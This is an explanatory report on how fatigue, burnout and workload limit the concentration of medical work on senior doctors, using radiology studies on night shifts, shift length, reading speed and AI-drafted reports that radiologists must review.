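# Clinician fatigue and burnout as limits on concentrating medical work on senior doctors

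## Why medical work collects on senior doctors, and what limits it

In hospitals, doctors in training do much of the medical work, AI systems have begun to do some, and a fully trained specialist checks the result and takes responsibility for it. Fatigue and burnout limit how much work a hospital can send these specialists before their checking gets worse or they leave. Radiology, the specialty that interprets X-rays and other scans, shows this arrangement most clearly because nearly all of a radiologist's work ends in a signed, timestamped report.

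### One reporting day

Senior radiologists in teaching hospitals often start the day by reviewing trainees' readings from the night before. Under the University of Toledo's radiology policy (2023), trainees on call often have to give a preliminary reading, which they record for a senior radiologist to review. During normal hours, the two go through the images together and the trainee dictates the report.

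Software now writes some first drafts. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at three Chinese hospitals in which two junior radiologists separately reported each chest X-ray, one by editing an AI model's draft and the other without a draft. A senior radiologist then reviewed and revised their reports before the hospital issued them. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a process without trainees at a 12-hospital system in the Chicago area. The model placed a draft in the reporting software within seconds of the scan, and the radiologist corrected it much as they would a trainee's.

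AI researchers use the term "human in the loop" when a person must review or approve an AI system's output before anyone uses it. Radiology departments had a procedure for checking drafts written by less qualified people before they adopted AI, and they now use it for the software's output too.

### Who counts as a senior doctor, and what stays with them

A senior doctor here is a fully trained specialist who has final responsibility for a patient's care. American hospitals call this person an attending, British hospitals a consultant, and Korean teaching hospitals a professor or faculty member. A trainee is a qualified doctor still in specialist training, such as an intern or resident.

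*The Benefits of Consultant-Delivered Care* (2012), published by Britain's Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, defines a consultant as a hospital doctor with one of two certificates that allow entry to the national specialist register. The Academy, which represents the specialties' professional bodies, concedes that "fully trained" is a loose phrase, since doctors go on learning and some believe the certificate means different things in different specialties. The definition covers both a specialist who qualified last month and one with 25 years of practice, and there is no reason to assume that both can carry the same workload.

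Senior doctors cannot delegate some of their work. Difficult cases are deliberately passed up to them. ACGME International, which accredits training programmes, requires each programme to set out when a trainee must contact the supervising doctor. The Academy supports passing difficult cases to senior doctors because they have more experience and may have seen a rare presentation before. As a result, a senior doctor's cases are harder than the department's average.

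Supervision is even harder to delegate, because the supervisor has to be present. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays a supervising doctor for a trainee's work mostly only if the supervisor was there for the critical parts. CMS's *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2024) are stricter for services billed by time. Medicare pays for a 20-to-30-minute service, for example, only if the supervisor was present for 20 to 30 minutes. In certain primary care clinics, trainees may handle simpler visits alone, but the supervisor must still review the care.

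Work also collects on senior doctors because reports need their signature. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Teaching setting requirements for the interpretation of diagnostic radiology* generally limit Medicare payment to scans that a doctor past training has either read or reviewed. UTHealth's *Teaching Physician Attestations*, a Houston medical school's instructions to its staff, requires the supervisor to state that he or she personally looked at both the image and the trainee's interpretation, and either agreed with the interpretation or edited it. Done properly, this review is a second reading of the scan. The doctor who signs is responsible for the report, regardless of who or what wrote the first draft.

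The Royal College of Surgeons of England goes further and argues that a patient's care cannot easily be split into parts, because illness, psychology and family circumstances interact and the consultant has to consider them together. The College is describing its own profession, and radiology departments routinely split drafting from checking. But the College is right that splitting has a drawback, since the person who checks has usually seen less of the case than the person who drafted.

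### Three routes by which work moves up

The first reason work collects on senior doctors is that trainees are missing or limits on their hours send them home. Hill, Safdar and colleagues (2021) write in *Teaching Physician Supervision* that most academic radiology departments rely on trainees to meet growing clinical demand. In England, trainees can file a report when their work runs past contracted hours, and an official called the guardian of safe working hours has to assure the hospital's board that the hours are safe. When a trainee leaves and no other trainee is free, a senior doctor takes over the unfinished work. The extreme case is South Korea, where trainees resigned en masse in 2024.

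Policy is the second way work collects on senior doctors. In its 2012 report, the Academy argued for consultant-delivered care, in which a consultant is present around the clock or readily available to take direct responsibility for patients. Its reasons included faster decisions, better outcomes, fewer unnecessary investigations and better teaching. The Academy admitted that no top-grade evidence supported the case and relied on the consistency of many weaker studies. By December it had a specific standard, reported in National Health Executive's *Seven Day Consultant Present Care published* (2012), that a consultant should review each patient at least once every 24 hours, including on weekends and bank holidays.

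Nigel Edwards of the King's Fund, a health policy institute, objected in *Consultant led and delivered services* (2012) that the model would need major investment that might not be feasible, although it looks like a simple matter of hiring more consultants and putting them on shifts. The Academy itself accepted that consultants would have to spend more time in hospital and work differently. The reasoning also has a gap, because comparing consultants with trainees shows, at best, how consultants perform under their existing hours. It cannot show how they would perform once they work the extra evenings and weekends.

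AI drafts that need a doctor's approval are the newest way for work to collect on senior doctors. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the US regulator, the FDA, had given its tool for drafting chest X-ray reports Breakthrough Device Designation, a status that speeds up regulatory review (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same status for its own drafting software in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Harrison.ai's software is still investigational and has no FDA clearance. The company promises that a radiologist will review, edit and approve every report, which is meant to keep the software safe but also takes up radiologists' time.

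Software that only marks suspicious areas creates checking work too. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that radiologists have to track down every detection and decide which are false, which can slow them down. Drafting software also fills the senior doctor's queue faster than a trainee, who works at a human pace, with pauses. The software has a draft ready for every scan almost as soon as the scanner finishes, so the department's speed comes to depend on how fast someone is willing to sign the drafts.

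### Fatigue, burnout and workload

People use these words interchangeably, and the difference matters because each problem has its own remedy.

Fatigue is a short-term loss of alertness and performance from lack of sleep, night work or long periods on task. Medicine has no agreed definition of its own. *The impact of staff fatigue on patient safety*, a report by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety in England's health service, borrowed one from aviation: a "physiological state of reduced mental or physical performance capability" that follows from sleep loss, long wakefulness, the body clock or workload. An earlier HSSIB report separated acute fatigue, which builds within a day or two (for example, in a nurse who stays on after a 12-hour shift), from cumulative fatigue, which builds over several days of short sleep. A third kind, circadian fatigue,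 comes from the body clock and is typical between two and six in the morning. Rest reverses acute and cumulative fatigue but only partly helps with circadian fatigue, because the body clock still lowers a well-rested doctor's alertness at four in the morning.

Burnout takes months or years to develop. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) describes it as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress "that has not been successfully managed", and the organisation's disease classification lists it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. Its three dimensions are exhaustion, cynicism or distance towards the job, and a reduced sense of effectiveness. A week's holiday may cure a doctor's tiredness but not the burnout, because the doctor returns to the same job, so the remedy has to include changes to the job. Workload is only one of the six drivers that Parikh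 and Lexa list in *Radiologist burnout* (2026). The others are control over one's work, life outside it, isolation from colleagues, the culture of the organisation, and inefficiency.

Workload describes the work rather than the doctor doing it. For radiology, Parikh and Lexa define it as the product of the number, size and complexity of examinations per unit of time. It can change within the hour, and fewer cases, easier cases, more doctors or more time would reduce it.

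Workload, fatigue and burnout do affect one another. The aviation definition of fatigue includes workload as a cause, and hospital staff told HSSIB that fatigue led to burnout or made it worse. Staff also tended to say "burnout", "tired" or "exhausted" where the investigators would have said "fatigue", and one hospital trust asked its staff to remove the word "fatigue" from the title of a guidance document. The choice of word matters because a manager who hears "burnout" may offer a wellbeing course to someone who needs sleep.

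### How researchers measure them

The easiest way to measure fatigue is to ask people about it. On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, people rate how sleepy they feel at that moment, from extremely alert to fighting sleep. On the Epworth scale, they rate how likely they are to doze off in everyday situations, so it measures a general tendency and would miss the effect of one bad night. Radiology researchers have favoured the Swedish Occupational Fatigue Inventory, a questionnaire that covers lack of energy and physical discomfort as well as sleepiness. All three rely on self-assessment, and HSSIB concluded that staff are poor judges of their own fatigue.

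Performance tests avoid that problem. In the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, a person presses a button each time a signal appears, and the test records responses and missed signals. In the Maintenance of Wakefulness Test, a person is told to stay awake in a dim room. For radiologists there are also eye measurements, such as how well the lens shifts focus between near and far, which declines with tiredness. But Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) explain in *Fatigue in radiology* that very little research connects scores on any of these measures with missed abnormalities.

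Researchers therefore often track accuracy over a session or a working day instead of using the instruments. But important misses are uncommon in ordinary practice, so a study needs either a very large number of cases or an artificial set with many abnormal scans. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton doubt that radiologists behave the same way with such sets as they do at work.

Hospital incident logs are even weaker evidence. One English trust asked both the person who reported each safety event and the person who investigated it whether fatigue had contributed. HSSIB found that, out of 28,629 reports, reporters said it had in 1,351 and investigators in 377. Neither figure is a reliable count, and HSSIB warns against treating a low number in such a log as proof of low risk.

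The standard instrument for measuring burnout is the Maslach Burnout Inventory. The version for health and other service workers has 22 statements, which respondents rate by how often each applies, from never to every day. Nine statements cover emotional exhaustion, five cover depersonalisation (treating patients as objects, roughly the cynicism of the WHO definition) and eight cover personal accomplishment. Studies of doctors commonly count someone as burned out if they score at least 27 out of 54 for exhaustion or at least 10 out of 30 for depersonalisation. These cut-offs are conventions, and changing them changes the measured prevalence. Parikh and Lexa add that the inventory's validation is less robust in China than in the United States, which matters when researchers compare countries. The inventory also does not measure whether a doctor reads scans correctly, and surveys of current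 staff miss colleagues who have already quit.

Departments already count cases, but a count is an imperfect measure of workload because it treats a normal chest X-ray and a scan of a brain after tumour surgery as equal. American departments partly correct for this with work relative value units, the payment system's estimate of the effort in each type of service. Parikh and Lexa note that these units ignore the complexity of the individual case, so a straightforward scan and a baffling one of the same type score the same. If AI took the easy normal scans off the list, the count would fall while the average difficulty rose. The Medicare rule on reading and reviewing makes workload even harder to measure, because a signed report can mean that the senior doctor did a complete reading or only checked somebody else's.

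Time stamps come closer to measuring effort. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency* (2026), an analysis of CT reports at two Beijing hospitals, timed each draft from when the radiologist loaded the images to the click on "Submit". The researchers excluded times under half a minute or over 40 minutes, about 5% of the total, as probable system errors or interruptions. They also excluded night shifts and timed only the junior radiologist's draft. Those choices were reasonable for a study of drafting, but they leave out the senior doctor's review and the hours when that doctor is likely to be most tired.

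All of these instruments need to help show how much accuracy, speed, supervision or retention is lost when a senior doctor takes on one more task. Preventing a loss in one of the four can cause a loss in another. A conscientious radiologist with ten extra drafts to sign may stay accurate by reading more slowly, by spending less time with the trainee, or by staying late for a year before resigning. A study that measured only the error rate would record no harm in any of these cases.

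## How long shifts and night work affect diagnostic accuracy

A radiologist at five in the morning is usually short of sleep, awake when the body clock promotes sleep, and many hours into the same task. All three impair the reading of scans. Because they occur together at the end of a night shift, most studies of night work can measure only their combined effect.

### How fatigue changes the reading of a scan

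Lost sleep slows thinking and weakens working memory, and a doctor whose thinking is slowed makes more errors when reading scans under time pressure. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) also describes microsleeps, which last a few seconds and often go unnoticed by the sleeper. During one, the doctor's eyes may stay open while the brain fails to process what is on the screen.

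The body clock affects performance. In laboratory tests of vision, memory and movement, people generally do better as the day goes on and worse through the night, according to the research that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton review. Radar operators also became less likely to spot enemy ships and aircraft the longer they watched the screen, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

To report a fracture, a radiologist has to bring the image into focus, look at the right spot and decide that it shows a fracture. Researchers have found signs of trouble at each step.

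In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy* (2010), Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues had 20 senior radiologists and 20 trainees read 60 bone examinations, half of them with a fracture, once before any clinical work and once after a day of it. After the workday, the readers felt more tired and their eyes focused less accurately. Their accuracy in detecting fractures, measured as the area under the curve, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This is the chance that a reader rates a random image with a fracture as more suspicious than a random image without one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. The loss was small, and according to AuntMinnie's *Long shifts may reduce radiologists' ability to focus* (2010), the researchers thought their sample was only just large enough to detect it. They had also expected eye strain to slow reading, but reading times did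 not increase.

The way radiologists search images changes more clearly after a night shift. Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns*, tracked the eyes of five faculty radiologists and seven trainees as they looked for fractures in 20 bone X-rays, 15 of which had one. Each reader did this at 4 p.m., near the end of a nine-hour day shift, and at 8 a.m., after a nine-hour night shift. After the night shift, average viewing time rose from 24.8 to 35.9 seconds per case. The readers' eyes stopped at 105 points per image instead of 65, and took 14.9 seconds to reach the fracture instead of 11.1.

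Despite the extra time, the readers missed 72 of 180 chances to find a fracture after the night shift, compared with 56 after the day shift, and their false alarms rose from four to seven out of 60. The gap might have been wider if the "not fatigued" session had taken place in the morning, when readers were fresh. It came at the end of a working day, when Krupinski's readers were already less accurate.

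The eye-tracking data also show that radiologists can miss a fracture even when they look directly at it. When tired, readers looked at the fractures they missed for an average of 0.55 seconds, compared with 0.69 seconds in the day session. They looked longer than usual at the fractures they reported. Hanna and colleagues infer that a tired radiologist needs more time to accept a suspicious spot as a fracture, and spends less time on spots that attract less attention.

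Fatigue can also change how readily doctors flag a possible problem. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2022) publicised a study of three-dimensional mammograms in which less-experienced radiologists called more women back for further imaging when reading scans later in the day. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes decision fatigue as an unconscious turn to mental shortcuts after hours of continuous decision-making. A shortcut could mean calling the patient back to be safe or passing over a faint shadow. These have very different consequences, and a study that counts only missed findings will leave out any extra recalls.

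Tired radiologists do not always slow down. Hanna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists read the last five CT scans of the bowel 29% faster than the first five. To explain the difference from their own results, they suggest that night work makes people sleepy while the end of a day makes them impatient, or that their own readers took extra care because they were being watched. In a busy department, a tired radiologist may not be able to take 45% longer over each case.

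### Error rates in hospital records

To estimate how often fatigue affects real patients, researchers use records in which a second radiologist has checked the first one's report. They usually count major discrepancies, meaning differences large enough to affect the patient's care.

The most careful comparison of diagnostic accuracy by day and by night comes from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. In *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments*, Patel, Pizzitola and colleagues (2020) studied 10,090 scans of the abdomen and pelvis read by 32 fellows, radiologists who had finished their general training and were now training in a subspecialty. Senior radiologists reread every scan. The fellows made errors that mattered for care in 2.0% of daytime scans and 3.0% of night scans, and 22 of the 32 did worse at night. The error rate was 3.7% in the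 second half of the night.

Yee (2020), in *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, gives error rates of 1.1% in the morning, 2.6% in the afternoon, 2.5% in the evening and 3.7% after midnight. The rise from morning to afternoon was not statistically significant, but the afternoon and evening rates are nearly the same, which suggests that hours already worked may matter as well as darkness. Workload does not explain the result, because the fellows' night shifts were less intense than their day shifts. The choice of reviewer does not explain it either, because Fischer (2020), in *Radiologists make more errors when interpreting CT studies at night*, reports that the gap between day and night stayed the same among the 9,610 scans that abdominal specialists had reviewed.

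Fully trained radiologists are also less accurate at night, though the difference is much smaller in absolute terms. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.88 million scans that radiologists at a US teleradiology company read remotely for client hospitals. For common scans, the rate of major discrepancies was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. For advanced scans such as MRI, it was 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. The paper also reports a relative risk of 0.57 for common scans by day compared with overnight, although the raw rates differ by only one major discrepancy in 10,000 scans.

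Trainees' error rates rise towards the end of night shifts. Ruutiainen, Durand and colleagues (2013), in *Increased error rates in preliminary reports issued by radiology residents*, found 79 major discrepancies in 8,062 reports. The rate was about 2% in the last two hours of 12-hour night shifts and 1% earlier in the shift.

| Study | Readers | Comparison | Errors per 1,000 scans | Extra errors per 1,000 |
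|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Fellows | Day and night | 20 and 30 | 10 |
| Patel and colleagues | Fellows | First and second half of the night | 25 and 37 | 12 |
| Ruutiainen, Durand and colleagues | Trainees | Earlier hours and last two hours of a 12-hour night | 10 and 20 | 10 |
| Zhou and colleagues, common scans | Fully trained | Day and overnight | 1.3 and 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, advanced scans | Fully trained | Day and overnight | 1.5 and 2.3 | 0.8 |

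The studies in the table counted errors differently, so the 15-fold difference in their error rates doesn't measure how much full training improves a radiologist's accuracy. At the Mayo Clinic, senior radiologists reread each scan, and the researchers also counted errors that affected only later follow-up. The teleradiology figures include only errors that client hospitals found and logged, which is probably a smaller share. The relative increase in errors is more comparable across studies. It is about 50% in the Mayo data and for advanced teleradiology scans, and close to zero for common teleradiology scans.

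The largest study of shift length is weaker evidence than its size suggests. *Effect of shift, schedule, and volume on interpretive accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018) found 4,294 major discrepancies in 2.9 million examinations from a teleradiology practice, or 1.5 per 1,000. Shifts with at least one such error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. Health Imaging's *Long hours, high volumes escalate likelihood of radiologist error* reports that shifts with an error were also longer, averaging 8.97 hours compared with 7.98 for shifts without one.

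But a shift with more examinations has more chances of containing an error, even if the radiologist never tires. If every examination carried the same risk, the average number of examinations in a shift with an error would be roughly the mean plus the variance divided by the mean. With the study's mean of 67.6 and standard deviation of 60.24, that comes to about 121, almost exactly what the researchers observed. The same calculation for shift length, assuming a steady rate of examinations, gives about 8.9 hours. So neither difference shows that the risk per examination went up.

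The timing of errors within shifts is better evidence. Significantly more errors came late in shifts than early, with a peak between the 10th and 12th hours. A late rush of scans could explain some of that peak, but it would have to be large to explain all of it.

Jan Vosshenrich and colleagues at University Hospital Basel used a finer measure that does not depend on rare errors. RSNA's *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting* describes how they compared 117,402 trainee drafts with the final reports approved by senior radiologists. They used Jaccard similarity, the share of words that two texts have in common, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Drafts needed more editing as the day went on, especially on Fridays, when similarity was 16% lower at the end of the shift than at 8 a.m.

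The score counts a change of style the same as a missed tumour, so it cannot be converted into errors per 1,000 scans, but it can detect changes within a single day. Similarity rose again after lunch and when a rested trainee joined an on-call shift. Harder afternoon cases might explain a steady decline, but probably not a recovery after lunch.

### Why some departments find no night effect

In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 8,338 emergency reports drafted by 14 junior radiologists at Shanghai General Hospital. Senior radiologists made changes that could affect care in 25.1% of the day reports and 21.9% of the night reports, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate fell within shifts, from 28.9% to 22.2% by day and from 22.9% to 19.1% at night.

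The hospital limits shifts to 12 hours and gives radiologists at least 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. Wu and colleagues suggest that this rest protected them, but also offer two other explanations. The juniors had fewer reports to write late at night, 10 an hour instead of 30 in the evening, which left them almost six minutes for each. The seniors who corrected the reports were also on shift. If they tired, they would have caught fewer mistakes, and the correction rate would have fallen even though the reports were no better. At the Mayo Clinic, senior radiologists reread the night's scans the following day, so reviewer fatigue is a less likely explanation there.

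Paediatric radiology is another exception. Aquino and colleagues describe an analysis of "learning opportunities", cases that radiologists identified for discussion through a peer-review system. The rate was highest for reports from 5 p.m. to 10 p.m. and lowest for those from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., even though the overnight shift had the most scans per radiologist-hour. This may be because the radiologists who work overnight are suited to it. Aquino and colleagues note that "evening types" adapt better to night work, and that radiologists who work many nights a year report feeling less overwhelmed, probably because they chose the job.

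*Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen et al., 2023) found no significant increase in errors on evening or night shifts. The published *Correction* to the paper reports that 18% of missed diagnoses occurred between 3 p.m. and 5 p.m. and treats this as a sign of fatigue, but without the number of images read in those hours, the share doesn't show whether the error rate was higher.

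Studies with few scans can also miss a real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, researchers need roughly 3,800 scans read by day and as many read by night. In *Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time*, an analysis of 2,947 ankle X-rays, major discrepancies increased after midnight, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

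The best-designed study with a negative result is the breast screening trial that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe, which covered more than a million women. Two readers examined each batch of about 35 mammograms. In half the pairs, both readers followed the same order, and in the other half one reader reversed it. If attention faded during a batch, reversing the order should have caught more cancers, because the two readers would not both have been tired when they reached the same women. Reversing the order made no difference to cancer detection (odds ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06). Readers also called fewer women back as they went on, without finding fewer cancers. Reading for longer therefore seems harmless or even useful in a short session of familiar work, but the trial did not test performance late in a long shift.

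Differences between day and night work complicate all the studies based on records. Night scans come disproportionately from emergencies, and fewer colleagues are around to give a second opinion. The mix of cases can affect accuracy more than fatigue does. In the study by Ruutiainen, Durand and colleagues, the odds of a major discrepancy were 5.4 times as high for cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, as for other images. After the researchers accounted for the type of scan and whether the patient was an inpatient, the odds were still 1.9 times as high in the last two hours of the shift.

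That adjustment cannot account for the pressure to finish. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Off-Hours Effect in Radiology* (2020) notes that a radiologist near the end of a shift may rush to complete dictations or prepare a handover. Rushing would produce the same late peak in errors even without fatigue, and a hospital would address it by overlapping shifts rather than by giving radiologists more time to sleep.

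### Whether seniority protects

Most of this evidence is about trainees, because senior doctors routinely reread trainees' reports. Often nobody rereads the seniors' own reports, so errors made by tired seniors are harder to find. The reader experiments are more useful for studying these errors because seniors and trainees read the same images.

In the bone study, Krupinski was surprised that fatigue affected trainees more than faculty, and speculated that seniors had learned to recognise when they were tired and adjust. In *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, Krupinski, Berbaum and Caldwell then tested 22 seniors and 22 trainees on chest CT scans. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that trainees' accuracy fell from 79% to 75% over the day, while the seniors' did not change. A third study in the series compared 20 radiologists who had worked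 eight hours with 20 who had not, and found no difference in how well they detected major fractures on CT.

Those experiments took place after a day's work. In the eye-tracking study, seniors did get worse after a night shift. Their area under the curve fell from 0.957 to 0.863, compared with a fall from 0.903 to 0.765 for trainees. All seven trainees declined, as did four of the five seniors. One senior dropped from 0.942 to 0.678, and without that person the seniors' average fall would be about 0.05 instead of 0.09. Five seniors are too few to tell how common so large a drop is.

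Even so, the tired seniors scored lower on average than the rested trainees. If that held more widely, replacing a rested trainee with a senior at the end of a night shift would not improve accuracy.

The fellows in the Mayo Clinic study were recently trained, and the study did not compare them with the seniors who reviewed their work. It therefore does not prove that seniors are just as vulnerable, although it is sometimes taken as proof. In an editorial that Yee quotes, the radiologist Michael Bruno wrote that "we are all subject to the same biologic and neurocognitive limitations". He is probably right, but the teleradiology data from fully trained radiologists are better evidence for this, at least for advanced scans.

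In a mammogram study reported in Radiology Business' *Time awake and hours slept significantly impact less experienced radiologists' performance*, less-experienced readers who had been awake for under two hours found far fewer lesions than those awake for eight to ten, so doctors woken by a call at night may also miss more. Experience may reduce this effect, but Aquino and colleagues note that people tolerate shifts in the body clock less well as they get older. The faculty in the eye-tracking study were between 36 and 43, so their results may be too optimistic for a 60-year-old consultant returning to the night rota.

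### What rest and shorter shifts achieve

The most direct evidence comes from shortening shifts. In *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate*, Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon (2011) compared trainees' errors before and after their department cut weekday night shifts from 12 hours to 10. Major discrepancies fell from 1.0% to 0.5% of all scans, and from 2.2% to 1.1% of CT scans.

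This is a larger drop than removing the last two hours of the shift would explain. Those hours had an error rate of 1.8%, so if scans were spread evenly over the night, removing them would have lowered the average only to about 0.8%. Perhaps trainees who expected a shorter night paced themselves better from the start. But the change happened in July, when American training programmes admit new trainees, so different people may also have worked the second half of the study. It is believable that the shorter shift reduced errors, but probably by less than half.

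Rest between shifts does not fully prevent errors at night. The Mayo Clinic fellows had at least 11 hours off before each off-hours shift and worked no more than five in a row before a 48-hour break. They still made more errors at night, as one would expect if much of the problem is circadian fatigue.

One rest rule may have increased errors. In *The Negative Impact of Limiting Consecutive Nights of Night Float*, Ruutiainen, Scanlon and Itri (2011) studied trainees who worked two-week runs of nights, with the middle Saturday off to comply with duty-hour limits. The trainees who covered that single night made major errors in 1.8% of reports, compared with 0.8% for trainees on the first Saturday of a run. The researchers suspect that people prepare less carefully for one isolated night. The evidence is limited, since the study compared only 25 nights with 27, but the same problem could arise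 in any hospital that fills gaps in its rota with a senior doctor who normally works days.

The evidence on consecutive night shifts is mixed. Patient Safety Solutions cites research from other industries in which the risk of an incident was 17% higher on the third night than on the first and 36% higher on the fourth. Peterson, Moore and colleagues expected a similar rise in radiology but did not find one in *Resident-faculty overnight discrepancy rates as a function of number of consecutive nights*. In 8,488 trainee reports, the rate of significant discrepancies was 2.2% on Monday, 2.4% on Thursday and 2.1% on Friday.

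Breaks look promising and are inexpensive. The improvement in Basel followed lunch breaks of 30 or 45 minutes, according to Health Imaging's *Workload fatigue is harming radiology residents’ reporting*. Aquino and colleagues also cite the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's advice to nap before and during night shifts and to use bright light at work. Sleep researchers have good evidence that these measures improve alertness, but a department adopting them would still have to check whether its radiologists missed fewer findings.

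Radiology has no agreed, evidence-based standard for night schedules. Aquino and colleagues summarise recommendations from other fields, which call for no more than three consecutive nights, at least 11 hours between shifts and shifts of nine hours or less. Frank Lexa of the American College of Radiology has proposed a 10-hour limit on shifts. A few hospitals avoid the body-clock problem by sending night scans abroad. Patient Safety Solutions describes a small American hospital whose night scans were read by radiologists in Israel, where it was daytime.

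A hospital that does not outsource its night work needs more people to shorten its shifts. Cutting two hours from every weekday night leaves about 520 hours a year for others to cover. If trainees are scarce, a senior radiologist covers them by starting earlier in the morning or staying later in the evening. Itri and colleagues measured errors only on the trainees' shifts, so their figures exclude any errors made by the people who covered the hours cut.

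## How reading volume and speed affect errors

Even a well-rested radiologist can miss a tumour when there are too many scans for the time available, because each case gets less time. Fatigue has a separate effect, making doctors use the time they have less effectively. Busy shifts usually involve both, so the clearest evidence on speed comes from experiments that change only how fast people read.

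### What happens when radiologists read faster

In the best-known of these experiments, published in 2015, five senior radiologists reported CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The researchers timed each radiologist's normal pace, then had each of them report 12 scans at that pace and 12 others of similar difficulty twice as fast. The radiologists had 6 major misses in 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (27%) at double speed.

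Four of the five radiologists did worse when hurried. With so few cases, the true increase in the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. The experiment is decent evidence that halving a radiologist's reading time is dangerous, but it provides little evidence about reading 10% faster, which is closer to what a hospital would ask for.

Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024), in *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, misreport the experiment as showing a 25% increase in the risk of missed findings. The risk rose by about 167%. The 25% probably comes from the miss rate at the faster speed.

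Hurrying probably causes errors by cutting the search short. A radiologist usually has to look straight at an abnormality for half a second to a second to recognise it. In one laboratory study of chest X-rays, readers missed more cancers when they saw each image for a second or less than when they had at least four seconds, but four seconds was about as good as unlimited time. They noticed obvious cancers within a quarter of a second and sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked.

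A CT scan takes longer to search because it consists of hundreds of slices, which the radiologist scrolls through. Some radiologists search each slice before moving on, while others keep their eyes on one part of the lung and scroll quickly through its depth. With either method, they see much of the scan only from the corner of the eye.

Radiologists also tend to search less carefully once they have found something, a habit known as satisfaction of search. Iannessi and colleagues show a case in which a radiologist measured a patient's known tumours and missed a large new one in the liver, visible on the same slice. Radiologists miss findings more often than they misinterpret them. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) examined 993 overnight reports by trainees in Nottingham. Of the 56 discrepancies that could have changed a patient's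 care, 45 were findings that the trainee had not mentioned.

Modest differences in reading speed seem to affect errors much less than doubling the speed does. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of CT scans of the bowel, found that radiologists spent an average of 30.5 minutes on a scan they called normal. Taking 16% longer, or about five minutes more per scan, was associated with only a 1% increase in polyp detection.

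That study compared different radiologists, so it doesn't reliably show what happens when one person speeds up, because experts are faster and more accurate than trainees. In the Shanghai emergency reports, Wu and colleagues found that two juniors who each drafted at least 500 reports at night needed corrections in 11% and 15% of them, while a colleague who drafted 285 needed corrections in half.

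A two-year study at a London teaching hospital also found that speed contributed less to errors than other human and technical factors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020). In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, the radiologists Muroff and Berlin warn against applying small pilot studies to every practice, a caution that applies well to the 2015 experiment.

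### What interruptions cost

Interruptions take time away from reading and can stop a radiologist partway through searching a scan. In one study, on-call radiologists received an average of 72 phone calls in a 12-hour night shift, or one every ten minutes, and spent 108 minutes on them. That is 15% of the shift, not counting the time it takes to find their place again. Urgent scans also interrupt reading, and Parikh and Lexa note that radiologists are getting more of them, particularly for strokes and major injuries.

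The effect on accuracy is less certain. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology*, write that additional interruptions can reduce the correctness of reports by 12%. They cite a 2014 study of phone calls and trainees' accuracy, but do not say how many interruptions cause this reduction or whether it is relative or in percentage points.

Even so, reducing interruptions is one of the easier remedies, and British radiologists recommend it in *How can we minimize errors caused by human factors?* (AuntMinnieEurope). A department can have someone else answer the phone without leaving any scans unread.

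### Case counts and errors in hospital records

Hospital records often show more errors on busy days, but longer lists alone can produce that pattern because each extra examination is another chance for error. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, the teleradiology study, has the same pattern. Its shifts with an error were also faster, averaging 13 examinations an hour compared with 11 on shifts without one. That gap does not show that faster reading raises the risk of error, because the hourly rate varied so much that shifts with an error would have averaged about 15 if every examination carried the same risk and all shifts were equally long.

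Vladimir Ivanovic and colleagues have studied how reading volume relates to errors by senior neuroradiologists at one American academic centre. Health Imaging reports that in their first analysis, shifts with an error averaged 46.6 scans and error-free shifts averaged 34.1. But a shift with more scans has more chances for an error, so the shifts with an error would have averaged about 44 scans even if the error rate per scan were the same on every shift.

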